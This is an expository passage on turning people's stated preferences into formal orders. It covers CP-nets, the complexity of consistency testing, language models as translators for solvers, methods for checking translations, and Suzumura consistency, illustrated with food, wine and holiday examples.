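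For the pessimistic reading, we start at the bottom with the meals that are not on the preferred side of any statement, and work upwards. The diner never called meat-red and meat-white equally good; the ties in the two orders arise because the procedure places each meal as high or as low as the statements permit.

Five rankings satisfy both statements on the optimistic reading, and fish-white is the single best meal in all of them. Five satisfy both on the pessimistic reading, and meat-white is the single worst meal in all of them. Only one ranking satisfies both statements on both readings: fish-white ≻ meat-red ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-white. This ranking plausibly describes the diner, but each reading adds a preference that the diner did not state. The optimistic reading implies that fish-white is better than meat-red, which would be wrong for someone whose favourite meal is steak with red wine.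 The pessimistic reading implies that fish-red is better than meat-white.

### Treating the specific statement as an exception

Most listeners would take "with red wine I prefer meat" as an exception to the general statement, so the translator can rewrite the general statement as "I prefer fish to meat, except with red wine". The two statements then translate to fish-white ≻ meat-white and meat-red ≻ fish-red, which are consistent. When nobody can ask the diner what they meant, this translation is safer than the optimistic or pessimistic reading because it adds no comparison between meals with different wines.

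Patel describes two earlier ways of handling exceptions. Tan and Pearl apply the most specific statements first and use a more general one only where it doesn't cause a contradiction. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy restrict the general statement to normal situations, in this case meals without red wine. This resembles another sense of ceteris paribus in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "other things being normal". In both methods, someone has to add information about which statement is more specific or which situations are normal.

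A taxonomy can supply some of that information. In *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains*, Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone (2025) consider a customer who prefers white wine to red but prefers Amarone, a red, to white. They count one statement as more specific than another if the second reverses every comparison in the first and also contains others. The Amarone statement meets this condition, so their program changes the general preference to "white wine over any red except Amarone".

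The example list has six bottles. The program treats preferences as weak, so before the change, the conflict makes the white wines and the Amarones equally good. Five of the six bottles then count as best. After the change, only the two Amarones and one bottle that neither statement covers count as best.

Transitivity can bring back a conflict that the program has removed. Suppose every autumn date is at least as good as every September date, except that 10 September is at least as good as 10 October. To make the exception, the program removes the comparison that puts 10 October at least as high as 10 September. But 10 October is still at least as good as 30 September, and 30 September is itself in autumn, so it is still at least as good as 10 September. By transitivity, these two comparisons restore the one that the program removed.

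Ciaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always both make the preferences transitive and remove every conflict of this kind. They identify two best compromises. One adds the comparisons that follow by transitivity, makes the exceptions, then adds what follows by transitivity again. The other makes the exceptions first, then follows the same three steps. The two can pick very different sets of best items from the same list, and the difference can grow in proportion to the list's length. So anyone who rewrites a statement to allow an exception should test the whole set of statements again.

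Two statements can conflict even when neither is more specific than the other, so neither can be treated as an exception. For example, "at lunch I prefer fish to meat" and "with red wine I prefer meat to fish" conflict when the diner has red wine at lunch. Directly opposed statements, such as "white is better than red" and "red is better than white", are also equally specific. In these cases the diner has to say which statement takes priority.

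### Conditional preference networks

Another approach is to have people state their conditions from the start. In a conditional preference network, or CP-net, a person says which other features affect their preference about each feature, then ranks its values for every combination of those other features. Boutilier and colleagues give an example about soup and wine, which works equally well with a main dish:

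| Feature | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main dish | nothing | fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | main dish | with fish, white ≻ red; with meat, red ≻ white |

Each preference holds with other things equal. An *improving flip* changes one feature to a value that the person prefers and keeps the others the same. One outcome is better than another if improving flips lead from the second to the first. From meat-white, we can change the wine to red, then the main dish to fish, then the wine to white. This series passes through all four meals, so the table fixes the complete ranking fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white.

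In this ranking, fish with the wrong wine is better than meat with the right one. In general, a preference about a feature takes priority over preferences about the features that depend on it, which the person filling in the table may not expect. The diner who prefers meat with red wine would disagree with this ranking, because their preference about the main dish depends on the wine. For that diner, the table needs a separate entry comparing fish and meat for each wine.

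A CP-net is *acyclic* if no feature depends on itself, directly or through other features. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net without ties has at least one ranking that satisfies it. To construct one, we start with a feature that depends on no others, here the main dish, and put all the fish meals above all the meat meals. Within each group the main dish is fixed, so the remaining features form a smaller acyclic CP-net, and we rank the group by repeating the step. The resulting ranking satisfies the preference about the main dish because every fish meal is above every meat meal, and it satisfies the preferences about wine because they compare only meals in the same group.

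Ties can break this guarantee. Someone might say "fish or meat, I don't mind", "with fish I prefer white wine" and "with meat I prefer red". On the ceteris paribus reading, these remarks contradict each other, since they give fish-white ≻ fish-red ∼ meat-red ≻ meat-white ∼ fish-white. The speaker probably meant that the wine should match the food and that the two well-matched meals are equally good. Recording fish-white ∼ meat-red in place of the original ties removes the contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two features as one in such cases, so that the person compares whole combinations of food and wine. Ties cause no contradiction in an acyclic network if switching between the tied values never changes the person's preferences about other features.

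If two features depend on each other, the preferences may or may not be consistent. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers meat to fish with red wine and fish to meat with white, and who also prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. These preferences are consistent, because they only put meat-red and fish-white above the other two meals. If the diner instead prefers fish to meat with red wine and meat to fish with white, but keeps the same wine preferences, each preference still makes sense alone, but together they form the cycle fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white ≻ fish-white.

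Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to devise sensible circular networks in many areas, because all the features in a circle have to be equally important, so they mostly study acyclic ones. But it is not unusual for a diner to want matching food and wine, and Goldsmith and colleagues point out that no acyclic network gives the same preferences.

### How hard it is to test general statements

With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten features give 1,024, which a computer can easily list and then check with the test for statements about single options. Forty features give about a trillion, too many to list in practice.

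Goldsmith and colleagues prove that testing whether a CP-net is consistent and deciding whether one outcome is better than another are both PSPACE-complete in general. These are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. Bienvenu and colleagues prove the same results for their general form and for von Wright's logic.

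Acyclic networks without ties need no consistency test. We can find the best outcome in time proportional to the number of features by going through them in order of dependence and giving each one its best available value, for example first fish, then white wine. Comparing two given outcomes is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this problem is NP-hard even in acyclic networks, so no known method solves every case quickly.

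Testing a set of statements for contradictions is often easier when no statement holds anything fixed. Bienvenu and colleagues draw an arrow from one statement to another if some outcome is on the losing side of the first and the winning side of the second. The set is contradictory exactly when the arrows form a circle that includes at least one strict statement. For example, "I prefer fish to meat" and "I prefer white wine to red" contradict each other on their strong readings. Meat with white wine is on the losing side of the first and the winning side of the second, so an arrow runs from the first to the second. Fish with red wine is on the opposite sides, so another arrow runs back.

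This method is fast if each side of a statement is a simple combination, such as "fish and white wine", and every combination of features is possible. More complicated descriptions make the problem hard again (co-NP-complete), because even checking whether some outcome fits two descriptions can take a long time. These results matter most for products with dozens of configurable features. If someone is choosing a dinner or a holiday by a handful of features, it is probably harder to work out which reading they meant.

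### Can wording reveal the intended reading?

Patel tried to infer the reading from a person's words, starting with 71 written dialogues with the French directory service that contained 206 expressions of preference. Patel used these to build a lexicon of 45 verbs, such as "prefer", "need" and "want", and 29 descriptors, such as "very", "less" and "not at all". Patel then translated the lexicon into English and combined the words into sentence templates. One template consists of "if", a condition and a basic statement of preference.

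Patel linked certain wordings to each reading:

- Emphasis, as in "I definitely want to be in London", suggests the strong reading.
- Phrases such as "all else equal" or "at equivalent rank" suggest the ceteris paribus reading.
- "But", "however" or a condition that reverses the preference suggests the optimistic or pessimistic reading.

Patel proposes choosing between the optimistic and pessimistic readings by asking about an option the person hasn't mentioned. Suppose a laptop buyer prefers Windows to MacOS, but MacOS to Windows on a small screen. Patel would ask whether laptops with Chrome OS are also acceptable. If they are, the optimistic reading fits better, because it places options as high as the statements permit. If they aren't, Patel would use the pessimistic reading, which places options as low as possible.

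In a crowdsourced trial, 56 people answered nine questions about buying a laptop. Patel found 535 matches with the templates in their answers.

| Type of answer | Example | Share | Readings Patel considered possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Not very" | 33.1% | strong or ceteris paribus |
| Direct, with a number | a budget or screen size | 33.6% | any |
| Basic | "The laptop needs to have good speakers" | 18.1% | strong or ceteris paribus |
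| Comparison | "I would prefer Windows 8 to MacOS" | 8.9% | optimistic or pessimistic |
| Conditional | "It's not as important if I own an external hard drive" | 5.2% | optimistic or pessimistic |

No template picks out a single reading. The direct and basic answers, about half of the total, could have either the strong or the ceteris paribus reading, which are the two that differ on whether fish-red beats meat-white. The treatment of comparisons is also questionable, because Patel's rules reserve the optimistic and pessimistic readings for comparisons with a word like "but" or "however", yet in the results Patel assigns those readings to comparisons in general.

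Patel presents the trial as a proof of concept. It produced about two and a half times as many preferences as the French dialogues, from fewer conversations, and Patel credits the language analysis for the increase. But 56 people each answered nine questions, which makes 504 answers and roughly one preference per answer. Asking about every feature could therefore explain most of the increase. Many of the verbs in the data also came from the questions.

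Patel neither asked the follow-up questions needed to settle on a reading nor measured how accurately the templates identified preferences. The readings came from Patel's rules, and participants never confirmed those readings. The French dialogues provide little further support, because Patel found wording there only for the strong reading.

Asking about specific outcomes would be a more direct test. A diner who says "I prefer fish to meat" could be asked to choose between fish with red wine and meat with white. Choosing the meat would rule out the strong reading. Preferring meat to fish when both come with red wine would rule out the ceteris paribus reading and reveal the exception before it caused a contradiction.

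## Using a language model as the translator

Translating statements by hand is slow when someone takes several paragraphs to describe their preferences. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions, can do much of this work. It recognises many ways of phrasing the same comparison, but it may fill gaps with comparisons the person never made. It is therefore safer to use the model only for translation and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist.

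### From the person's words to a solver and back

The work takes six steps:

1. List the options. The model gives each option one name and notes other expressions for it, so that "Dubrovnik" and "the Croatian place" count as one city. It also works out which cities "all of them" covers.
2. Extract the comparisons. For each one, the model copies the exact words that support it, including any condition such as "if it rains".
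3. Label each comparison strict, weak, tied or undecided. Denials such as "not better than" and claims of incomparability need labels of their own, because they forbid links.
4. Write the labelled comparisons in a formal language.
5. Run the solver, which returns an order that satisfies every constraint or reports that there is none.
6. Read the result back in plain words, next to the person's own.

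For the four holiday statements that clash, the result might look like this, where a, b, c and d are the scores of Athens, Bergen, Cork and Dubrovnik:

| The person's words | Label | Constraint | Read back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I prefer Athens to Bergen" | strict | a > b | "Athens is better than Bergen." |
| "Bergen is at least as good as Cork" | weak | b ≥ c | "Bergen is better than Cork, or they are equally good." |
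| "Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same to me" | tied | c = d | "Cork and Dubrovnik are equally good." |
| "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens" | strict | d > a | "Dubrovnik is better than Athens." |

No four numbers satisfy all of these constraints, so the solver reports a contradiction. (Scores are suitable only if every city must be ranked. Otherwise, the order needs different constraints.) Reading the tie back to the person as "equally good" also lets them correct it, for instance by saying that they hadn't decided.

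Only the first three steps need a language model. An ordinary program can turn each label into a constraint and each constraint into a fixed sentence. If that program is correct, any mistake must come from the list of options, the extracted comparisons or their labels, all of which a person can read.

Earlier research on comparative sentences dealt mainly with labelling. In *LLM-augmented Preference Learning from Natural Language*, Kang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used models to identify which of two colleges the writer of a comment on a college admissions forum preferred. The best model, GPT-4, reached an average F1 score of 0.715, against 0.57 for the best earlier classifier. (An F1 score of 1 would mean no missed or wrong labels.) The test put "equally good" and "no preference" in the same class, so it doesn't show whether the models could distinguish a tie from no comparison.

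### Asking the model for choices or scores

A shorter method is to ask the model to score each option from the person's text. In *LAPPI* (2025), a model reads a description of someone's preferences and gives each place they might visit a value, for example from 0 to 10. A solver then finds the best plan.

Scores can't reveal a contradiction between statements, because any list of numbers forms a ranking. For the holiday statements, a model might give Athens 8, Bergen 7, and Cork and Dubrovnik 6 each. These scores satisfy statements (1) to (3) but not statement (4), and the output includes no warning of this.

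The model can also choose on the person's behalf. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a model read a paragraph about a student's preferences and then choose between pairs of course schedules, about 300 times per student. The students were simulated, and another model wrote each paragraph from a set of numerical values, so the researchers could check every choice against those values.

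The small Llama model in the main experiment chose correctly 72% of the time when a template made it list the relevant preferences before choosing, and 60% of the time without the template. ChatGPT reached 72% to 74% with the template, and the reasoning model o1 scored over 80% in a short trial. These figures could be too high for real use, because real students may write less complete or less orderly paragraphs than a model working from a table of values.

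The choices were still useful for assigning courses. Soumalias and colleagues used them to train a statistical model of each student's values, with a method that tolerates wrong answers. The schedules that the simulated students received were worth 19% more on average than those based only on their original course ratings. But a test for contradictions doesn't tolerate wrong answers. If 28% of 300 choices are wrong, more than 80 links are wrong, and a single wrong link can complete a circle that the student's real preferences don't contain.

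Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another. They gave six models short descriptions of what someone wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Some questions asked for the most that the person would pay for one option. Others presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Each model answered all 300 questions 15 times.

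The two kinds of question should give consistent answers. Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $400 for one that costs $360. The cheaper flight is then worth $80 more than its price and the more expensive one $40 more, so the more expensive flight would have to cost $40 less to be equally attractive. If the model, asked to compare the two offers directly, answers that the more expensive flight could cost $20 more and still be as attractive as the cheaper one, this contradicts its earlier answers, which favoured the cheaper flight.

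For all six models, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that, for each description, a single dollar value per option fits the average answers. The best-fitting values were typically off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results for 42% to 88% of the 48 pairs of offers, and opposite preferences for one to six pairs.

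This test is stricter than a ranking requires, because the amounts have to agree as well as the direction. For a ranking, only the reversals matter, and these were fairly rare. People also give inconsistent answers about money, and the study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether models are less consistent. But if a program builds links from such judgments and then finds a contradiction, it has no way to determine whether the person or the model caused it.

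### Comparisons that the statements leave open

Most people compare only some of the possible pairs, so a translator has to leave the other pairs blank. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether four models recognise such gaps. They call a comparison determined if it follows from the given preferences, for example through a chain of them, and undetermined if it doesn't.

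In one experiment, the models read 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say whether one item was preferred to another. In some questions a chain of length nine connected the two items, and in the rest no chain did. The models answered freely or chose from a list that included "not enough information to decide". The table shows how often they were right.

| Model | Chain exists, free answer | Chain exists, list | No chain, free answer | No chain, list |
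|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

When the models could answer freely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every chain, but it also gave a definite answer whenever no chain existed, usually by counting how many items each one beat or lost to. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did well on the undetermined pairs partly because they stopped following long chains and called those pairs undetermined as well. Adding "not enough information" to the list of answers corrected the errors on undetermined pairs for every model, but made Claude much worse on the determined ones. How often a model answers "unknown" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often that answer is wrong.

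A solver can follow a chain of comparisons of any length without error, which is a good reason to use it, rather than the language model, for questions that depend on such chains. The model only has to record the comparisons that the person stated.

Models also made assumptions when no long chain was involved. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and soup. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer pizza and soup to sushi and burgers. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the models almost always chose the set containing the top-ranked item, even when the other set was 20 times as large. When the researchers presented the ranking in an everyday story about a person choosing a meal, GPT-5.2 recognised none of 60 undetermined comparisons as undetermined, and GPT-OSS 120B recognised about 2%. Both were right every time one set was clearly better.

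A human listener might make the same guess, and it could be a sensible one for an assistant ordering dinner. The scoring also counted a guess as wrong even if the model labeled it as an assumption. But giving credit for these answers raised the models' accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, because the models didn't label most of their guesses. When a translator records a guess as a link, it attributes that guess to the person.

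When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write and run programs, errors on long lists disappeared, but the answers to undetermined comparisons of sets were always wrong, because the models wrote their assumption into the program. Telling the models not to make assumptions, or showing them examples, didn't reliably help either.

### How often the formal version is right

Several systems have a language model write the constraints for a solver. An early one, *I Want It That Way* (2023), translates users' preferences into weighted Python constraints, and its solver looks for the solution whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, measured how well this approach works with newer models.

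In maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), the solver must satisfy every hard constraint but may break soft ones, keeping the total weight of those it breaks as low as possible. In a scheduling problem, "this job must come before that one" is hard and "this job should finish by time 4" is soft. Orvalho and colleagues wrote 300 such problems in ordinary language, drawn from three families. These were scheduling, independent set (choosing as many points of a network as possible with no two of them neighbours), and set cover (choosing groups that together cover every required item).

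They compared five methods. An answer counted as correct only if it satisfied every hard constraint and was optimal according to a reference version of the problem that the model never saw. GPT-5.5 got the following shares right:

| Method | Independent set | Scheduling | Set cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Reason step by step in words | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| Write a program without a solver | 13% | 9% | 45% |
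| Write a MaxSAT program | 32% | 41% | 76% |
| Plan the constraints, then write a MaxSAT program | 51% | 56% | 82% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.5 when using the solver, with or without a plan. Two smaller models did worse, and planning often lowered their scores. For example, Qwen3-Coder's score on scheduling fell from 22% to 4% with planning.

Preferences made the problems much harder. With a plan and a solver, GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the independent-set problems without added preferences but only 8% of those with the hardest kind of preference. Since the MaxSAT solver is exact, the drop probably comes mostly from how the model wrote down the preferences. When it writes them down wrongly, the solver finds the best answer to the wrong problem. Orvalho and colleagues could detect this because they had a reference version, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

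These problems involve much more than a few comparisons between cities, so the failure rates probably overstate the difficulty of translating everyday statements. MaxSAT also doesn't test consistency when the preferences are soft constraints. If they contradict each other, the solver violates those with the lowest total weight and still returns an answer. To test whether the statements are consistent, we have to make them all hard constraints.

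Newer models also translate better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) studied translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and only 21% of those it produced itself in one attempt. But mathematical statements are usually more explicit than everyday remarks, so these results don't show whether the newer models leave an unstated preference blank.

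Even a small error rate matters when every link has to be right. If a translator got each link right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all nine links in the holiday example right only about 76% of the time.

### How a translator creates a contradiction

Four kinds of mistake can make consistent statements look contradictory. The examples in this table are constructed.

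| Mistake | Constructed example | What the translator records | What the person said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading "as good as" as "better" | "The museum is as good as the zoo. Really, I like them equally." | museum ≻ zoo, museum ∼ zoo | museum ∼ zoo |
| Merging two options under one name | "I prefer the morning flight to the train, and the train to the evening flight." | flight ≻ train, train ≻ flight | morning flight ≻ train, train ≻ evening flight |
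| Dropping a condition | "If it rains, I'd rather visit the museum than the park. If it's sunny, I'd rather visit the park." | museum ≻ park, park ≻ museum | museum ≻ park in rain, park ≻ museum in sun |
| Filling in an unstated comparison | "I like Lisbon, Madrid and Nice. I'd pick Nice over Lisbon." | Lisbon ≻ Madrid, Madrid ≻ Nice, Nice ≻ Lisbon | Nice ≻ Lisbon |

In the last example, the translator treats the order in which the person lists the cities as a ranking. This mistake is easy to overlook because people sometimes list things from best to worst.

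The solver correctly reports a contradiction in all four cases, because the recorded links do contradict each other. If a program then asks the person which statement to give up, they may withdraw something true. If it instead merges every circle into a tie, it hides the translator's mistake and loses a real preference. When two links from neighbouring sentences directly oppose each other, a translation error is probably more likely than a change of mind, so it makes sense to check the translation before asking the person anything.

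Similar mistakes can hide a real contradiction. Suppose the person had said "I'd take the Croatian place over Athens" in statement (4), and the translator had listed "the Croatian place" as a sixth option. The translation would not place Dubrovnik above Athens, so the preferences would no longer form a circle, and the solver would return a ranking that the person's statements rule out. Getting a ranking from the solver therefore doesn't prove that the translation is right.

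### Checking the translation

Four checks are cheap enough to run on every set of statements.

| Check | Mistakes it can find | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text several times and compare the links | Occasional slips, and wordings with more than one reading | A mistake that the model makes every time |
| Change the order of the options and translate again | Links that depend on which option comes first | "As good as" read as "better" in both orders |
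| Turn the links back into sentences and compare them with the original | A wrong direction or strength, or a missing condition | A difference that the reader or judge overlooks |
| Find a quotation for every link | Links with no basis in the text | A real quotation that the model has misread |

Repeating a translation helps only with mistakes that vary from one run to the next. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers per question and still found large disagreements between the two kinds of question. Hosseini and colleagues reran 60 undetermined comparisons on two models with the random variation setting at zero, and the models again labelled none of them as undetermined. A model can therefore give the same translation several times and still be wrong.

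Comparing the translations link by link is also important. A solver can test whether two formal texts are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same orders satisfy both. But no order satisfies a contradictory text, so the solver would accept two completely different translations as matching if each contained a contradiction.

For the same reason, a test from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) is reliable only when the original text is consistent. In some of the paper's conditions, a model has to prove a given answer from a text or report failure. If separate runs prove an answer and its opposite from such a text, the two formal versions must differ, so at least one is unfaithful. The holiday statements are inconsistent, so a faithful translation of them proves both that Athens is better than Dubrovnik and that Dubrovnik is better than Athens.

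A program can check whether the order of the options affects the model's output by reversing the list. It can also swap two names throughout the text, for instance writing "Athens" for "Bergen" and vice versa. The names in the links should then swap too. If they don't, the model may be relying on what it has learned about the cities instead of what the person said.

Researchers have tested translation back into words most thoroughly. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model describe a formal text in English without seeing the original request, and another compare the description with the request. The researchers tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts from programming and mathematics, some deliberately mismatched. Averaged over matching and mismatched pairs, the method was right 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the formal language. A single model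 that saw both texts was right 80% to 84% of the time, or 83% to 89% when given a list of harmless differences to ignore.

Hiding the request from the model that writes the description helps the method catch mismatches. When Amster and colleagues showed the model the request, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the description began to echo the request. Fixed sentences such as "Bergen is better than Cork, or they are equally good" avoid this problem, since the program that produces them uses only the links.

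The advantage of translating back almost vanished for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge that Amster and colleagues tested. They also cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements in which translating back did clearly worse than judging directly. Their own method wrongly rejected between 8% and 22% of the correct formal texts.

A longer version of this check translates the English description back into logic and uses a solver to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two versions matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, a separate program still flagged changes in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed.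 That program makes mistakes too, so these figures are rough.

The method can't detect a condition that the first translation drops, because the English description and the second translation then lack it too, and the two translations match. Exceptions were among the rules that repeatedly failed the check, so statements such as "fish, except with red wine" may also fail. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead compares the texts clause by clause in both directions. For preferences, this would mean checking that each link has supporting words in the text and that each comparison or condition in the text appears in the links, which would reveal a dropped "if it rains".

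A check is more informative if it doesn't rely on the same kind of model as the translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) analyses a sentence's grammar with fixed rules, derives the possible logical forms and uses a solver to compare them with the model's version. It can keep several readings where the grammar allows them, but grammar alone can't determine whether "about the same" means a tie or indecision. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) tests a formal statement by examining what follows from it. In the holiday example, statements (1) and (2) imply a preference for Athens over Cork, so a program could ask the user, "So you'd choose Athens over Cork?" A "no" would point to a mistranslation or a change of mind.

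As translators improve, a growing share of the warnings from these checks will be false. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review found real translation errors in only four. A program that automatically rewrites every rejected translation could therefore do more harm than good. Showing the person the quotation and the sentence read back is safer, although each false warning takes some of their time.

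Quotations are the easiest thing to check, because a program can search the text for the exact words. But an accurate quotation can still mislead out of context. Kang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I used to think tea is better than coffee" and adds that this was some time ago. The words "tea is better than coffee" appear in the text, but the writer no longer holds that view. The quotation should include the surrounding sentences, so that whoever checks the link can see whether the writer still means it.

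## Choosing which order to require and testing the statements against it

Once we have a list of links, we need to know whether any order satisfies all of them. If we require a total preorder, which ranks every option and allows ties, a finite list of strict and weak links can be satisfied exactly when it contains no *strict cycle*, which is a chain of links that leads from an option back to itself and includes at least one strict link. The holiday statements contain the strict cycle A ≻ B ≽ C ≽ D ≻ A.

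### Why only strict cycles cause contradictions

A strict cycle rules out every ranking. Suppose some ranking satisfied all the links, and give each option a score that matches its place. As we follow the links around the cycle, the score never rises, and it falls at every strict link. We would then return to the first option with a lower score than it started with, which is impossible.

We also have to show that a ranking exists whenever there is no strict cycle. We can build one as follows:

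1. Put two options in the same group if links lead from each of them to the other, directly or through other options.
2. Every strict link now runs between two different groups. If x ≻ y lay inside a group, links would lead from y back to x and complete a strict cycle.
3. Links between groups can't form a circle, because all the groups on such a circle would have been a single group.
4. At least one group therefore has no link coming into it from another group. Otherwise we could keep following links backwards, and since there are finitely many groups, we would eventually repeat one and find a circle.
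5. Place that group at the top, set it aside and repeat the search among the groups that are left.

Options in the same group are tied. Each strict link leads from a higher group to a lower one, and each weak link either stays inside a group or leads to a lower one, so the ranking satisfies every link.

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial order can be extended to a total order that keeps every comparison. In 1976 Kotaro Suzumura showed that a relation, transitive or not, can be extended to a total preorder that keeps its strict preferences if and only if it has no strict cycle. Economists now call this condition *Suzumura consistency*.

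Suzumura started from a single "at least as good as" relation and counted x ≽ y as strict whenever y ≽ x was missing. With a list of spoken statements, that would again treat x as strictly preferred to y just because the speaker didn't also say y ≽ x. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, describe a version by Chambers and Echenique that lists the strict comparisons separately. It forbids any chain of comparisons that ends with a strict link back to its start, which is the condition we need here.

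Gorno and Monteiro also prove that preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when adding every comparison that follows by transitivity turns no strict preference into a tie. This suggests that a program that adds these comparisons first and then reports a four-way tie among the holiday cities should compare the result with the original list. It would then find that it has added B ≽ A even though the person said A ≻ B.

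### Running the test

In practice the test takes four steps:

1. Draw the links as arrows, each pointing from the option that is at least as good to the other one, and mark the strict arrows. A tie becomes two arrows in opposite directions.
2. Find the groups of options that can all reach one another along the arrows.
3. If a strict arrow has both ends in the same group, report a contradiction.
4. Otherwise, rank the groups so that every arrow between them points downwards.

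For the holiday statements, arrows lead from Athens to Bergen, then to Cork, Dubrovnik and back to Athens, so these four cities form one group. No arrow leads to Edinburgh, so it is a group by itself. Two strict arrows, A ≻ B and D ≻ A, lie inside the large group, so the statements contradict each other. Edinburgh's four strict arrows all run from Edinburgh to the large group, so they don't contribute to the contradiction.

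If statement (3) gives only the weak link D ≽ C, each city is its own group. Step 4 then produces the ranking Edinburgh, Dubrovnik, Athens, Bergen, Cork.

This ranking puts Bergen strictly above Cork, although the person said only that Bergen was at least as good. A ranking with the two cities tied would fit the statements just as well. To check whether a comparison follows from the statements, we can add its opposite and run the test again. If adding C ≽ B produced a contradiction, the statements would imply that Bergen is better than Cork. It doesn't, so the procedure introduced the strict preference.

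In the same way, x ≽ y follows if adding y ≻ x produces a contradiction. When the original links are consistent, this happens only if a chain of them already leads from x to y, because any contradictory cycle must include the new link. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) similarly uses Suzumura's theorem to show that if a transitive relation doesn't make b at least as good as a, some total preorder keeps all its comparisons and ranks a strictly above b. So a consistent list settles only the comparisons that follow from a chain of its links.

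In 1972, Robert Tarjan published a method that finds the groups in *linear time*, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of options plus the number of links, so a computer can check thousands of statements almost instantly. For a short list on paper, it is simpler to take each strict link x ≻ y and look for a path of arrows from y back to x.

### What incomparability changes

Partial and total preorders can satisfy exactly the same sets of positive comparisons, such as "better than", "at least as good as" and "equally good", so letting the order leave some options unranked never removes a contradiction among them. If a partial preorder satisfies a set of these comparisons, transitivity guarantees that the set contains no strict cycle, and some total preorder then satisfies it too.

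We can usually fill the gaps in many ways. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's lemma that if a transitive relation ranks no two options in a set against each other, we can put those options in any order and still extend the relation to a total one. If the holidaymaker had said only that Edinburgh beats the other four cities, all 75 rankings of those four would be possible.

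A total preorder compares every pair, so it can't satisfy "Cork and Dubrovnik can't be compared". A partial preorder can, provided that no chain of links connects the two cities. In the holiday example, the chain D ≻ A ≻ B ≽ C connects them. If the person withdrew statement (2), no chain would connect them, and the person could call the two cities incomparable without contradicting the other statements.

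If the person says that x is not better than y, but links lead from x to y, then x is at least as good as y without being better. The two must be tied, so we add y ≽ x. The new link may complete other chains, so we repeat this step until it adds nothing. The statements are then contradictory if the list contains a strict cycle, or if links lead in either direction between two options that the person called incomparable.

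The two orders therefore give different results for the example of Cork with and without breakfast. A total preorder treats "neither is better" as a tie, which makes the statements contradictory. In a partial preorder, Dubrovnik has no links to the other options, so the statements are consistent.

When a partial preorder is turned into scores, two options with equal scores may be either tied or incomparable, as Gorno and Monteiro point out. They also give an example in which no single set of scores can pick out the best options from every list. Suppose a is better than c, and b is incomparable with both. Either option is a permissible choice from a and b, so their scores would have to be equal. The same is true of b and c. But then a and c would also have equal scores, although a is better.

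### Differences too small to notice

The statements about the thousand cups of coffee also contain a strict cycle, because the person prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest one, but a long series of ties leads from the sweetest back to the unsweetened. Neither a total nor a partial preorder fits these statements, even though none of them is odd.

Luce's solution was the *semiorder*. Each option has a score, but one option counts as better only if its lead exceeds a fixed margin. If we set the margin to 1 and write u(x) for the score of x:

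- x ≻ y means u(x) > u(y) + 1
- x ≽ y means u(y) ≤ u(x) + 1

The weak link now means only that "y is not noticeably better than x". For the coffee drinker, we can let each grain of sugar lower the score by 0.01. Neighbouring cups are then far too close to tell apart, but the first cup scores 9.99 higher than the last.

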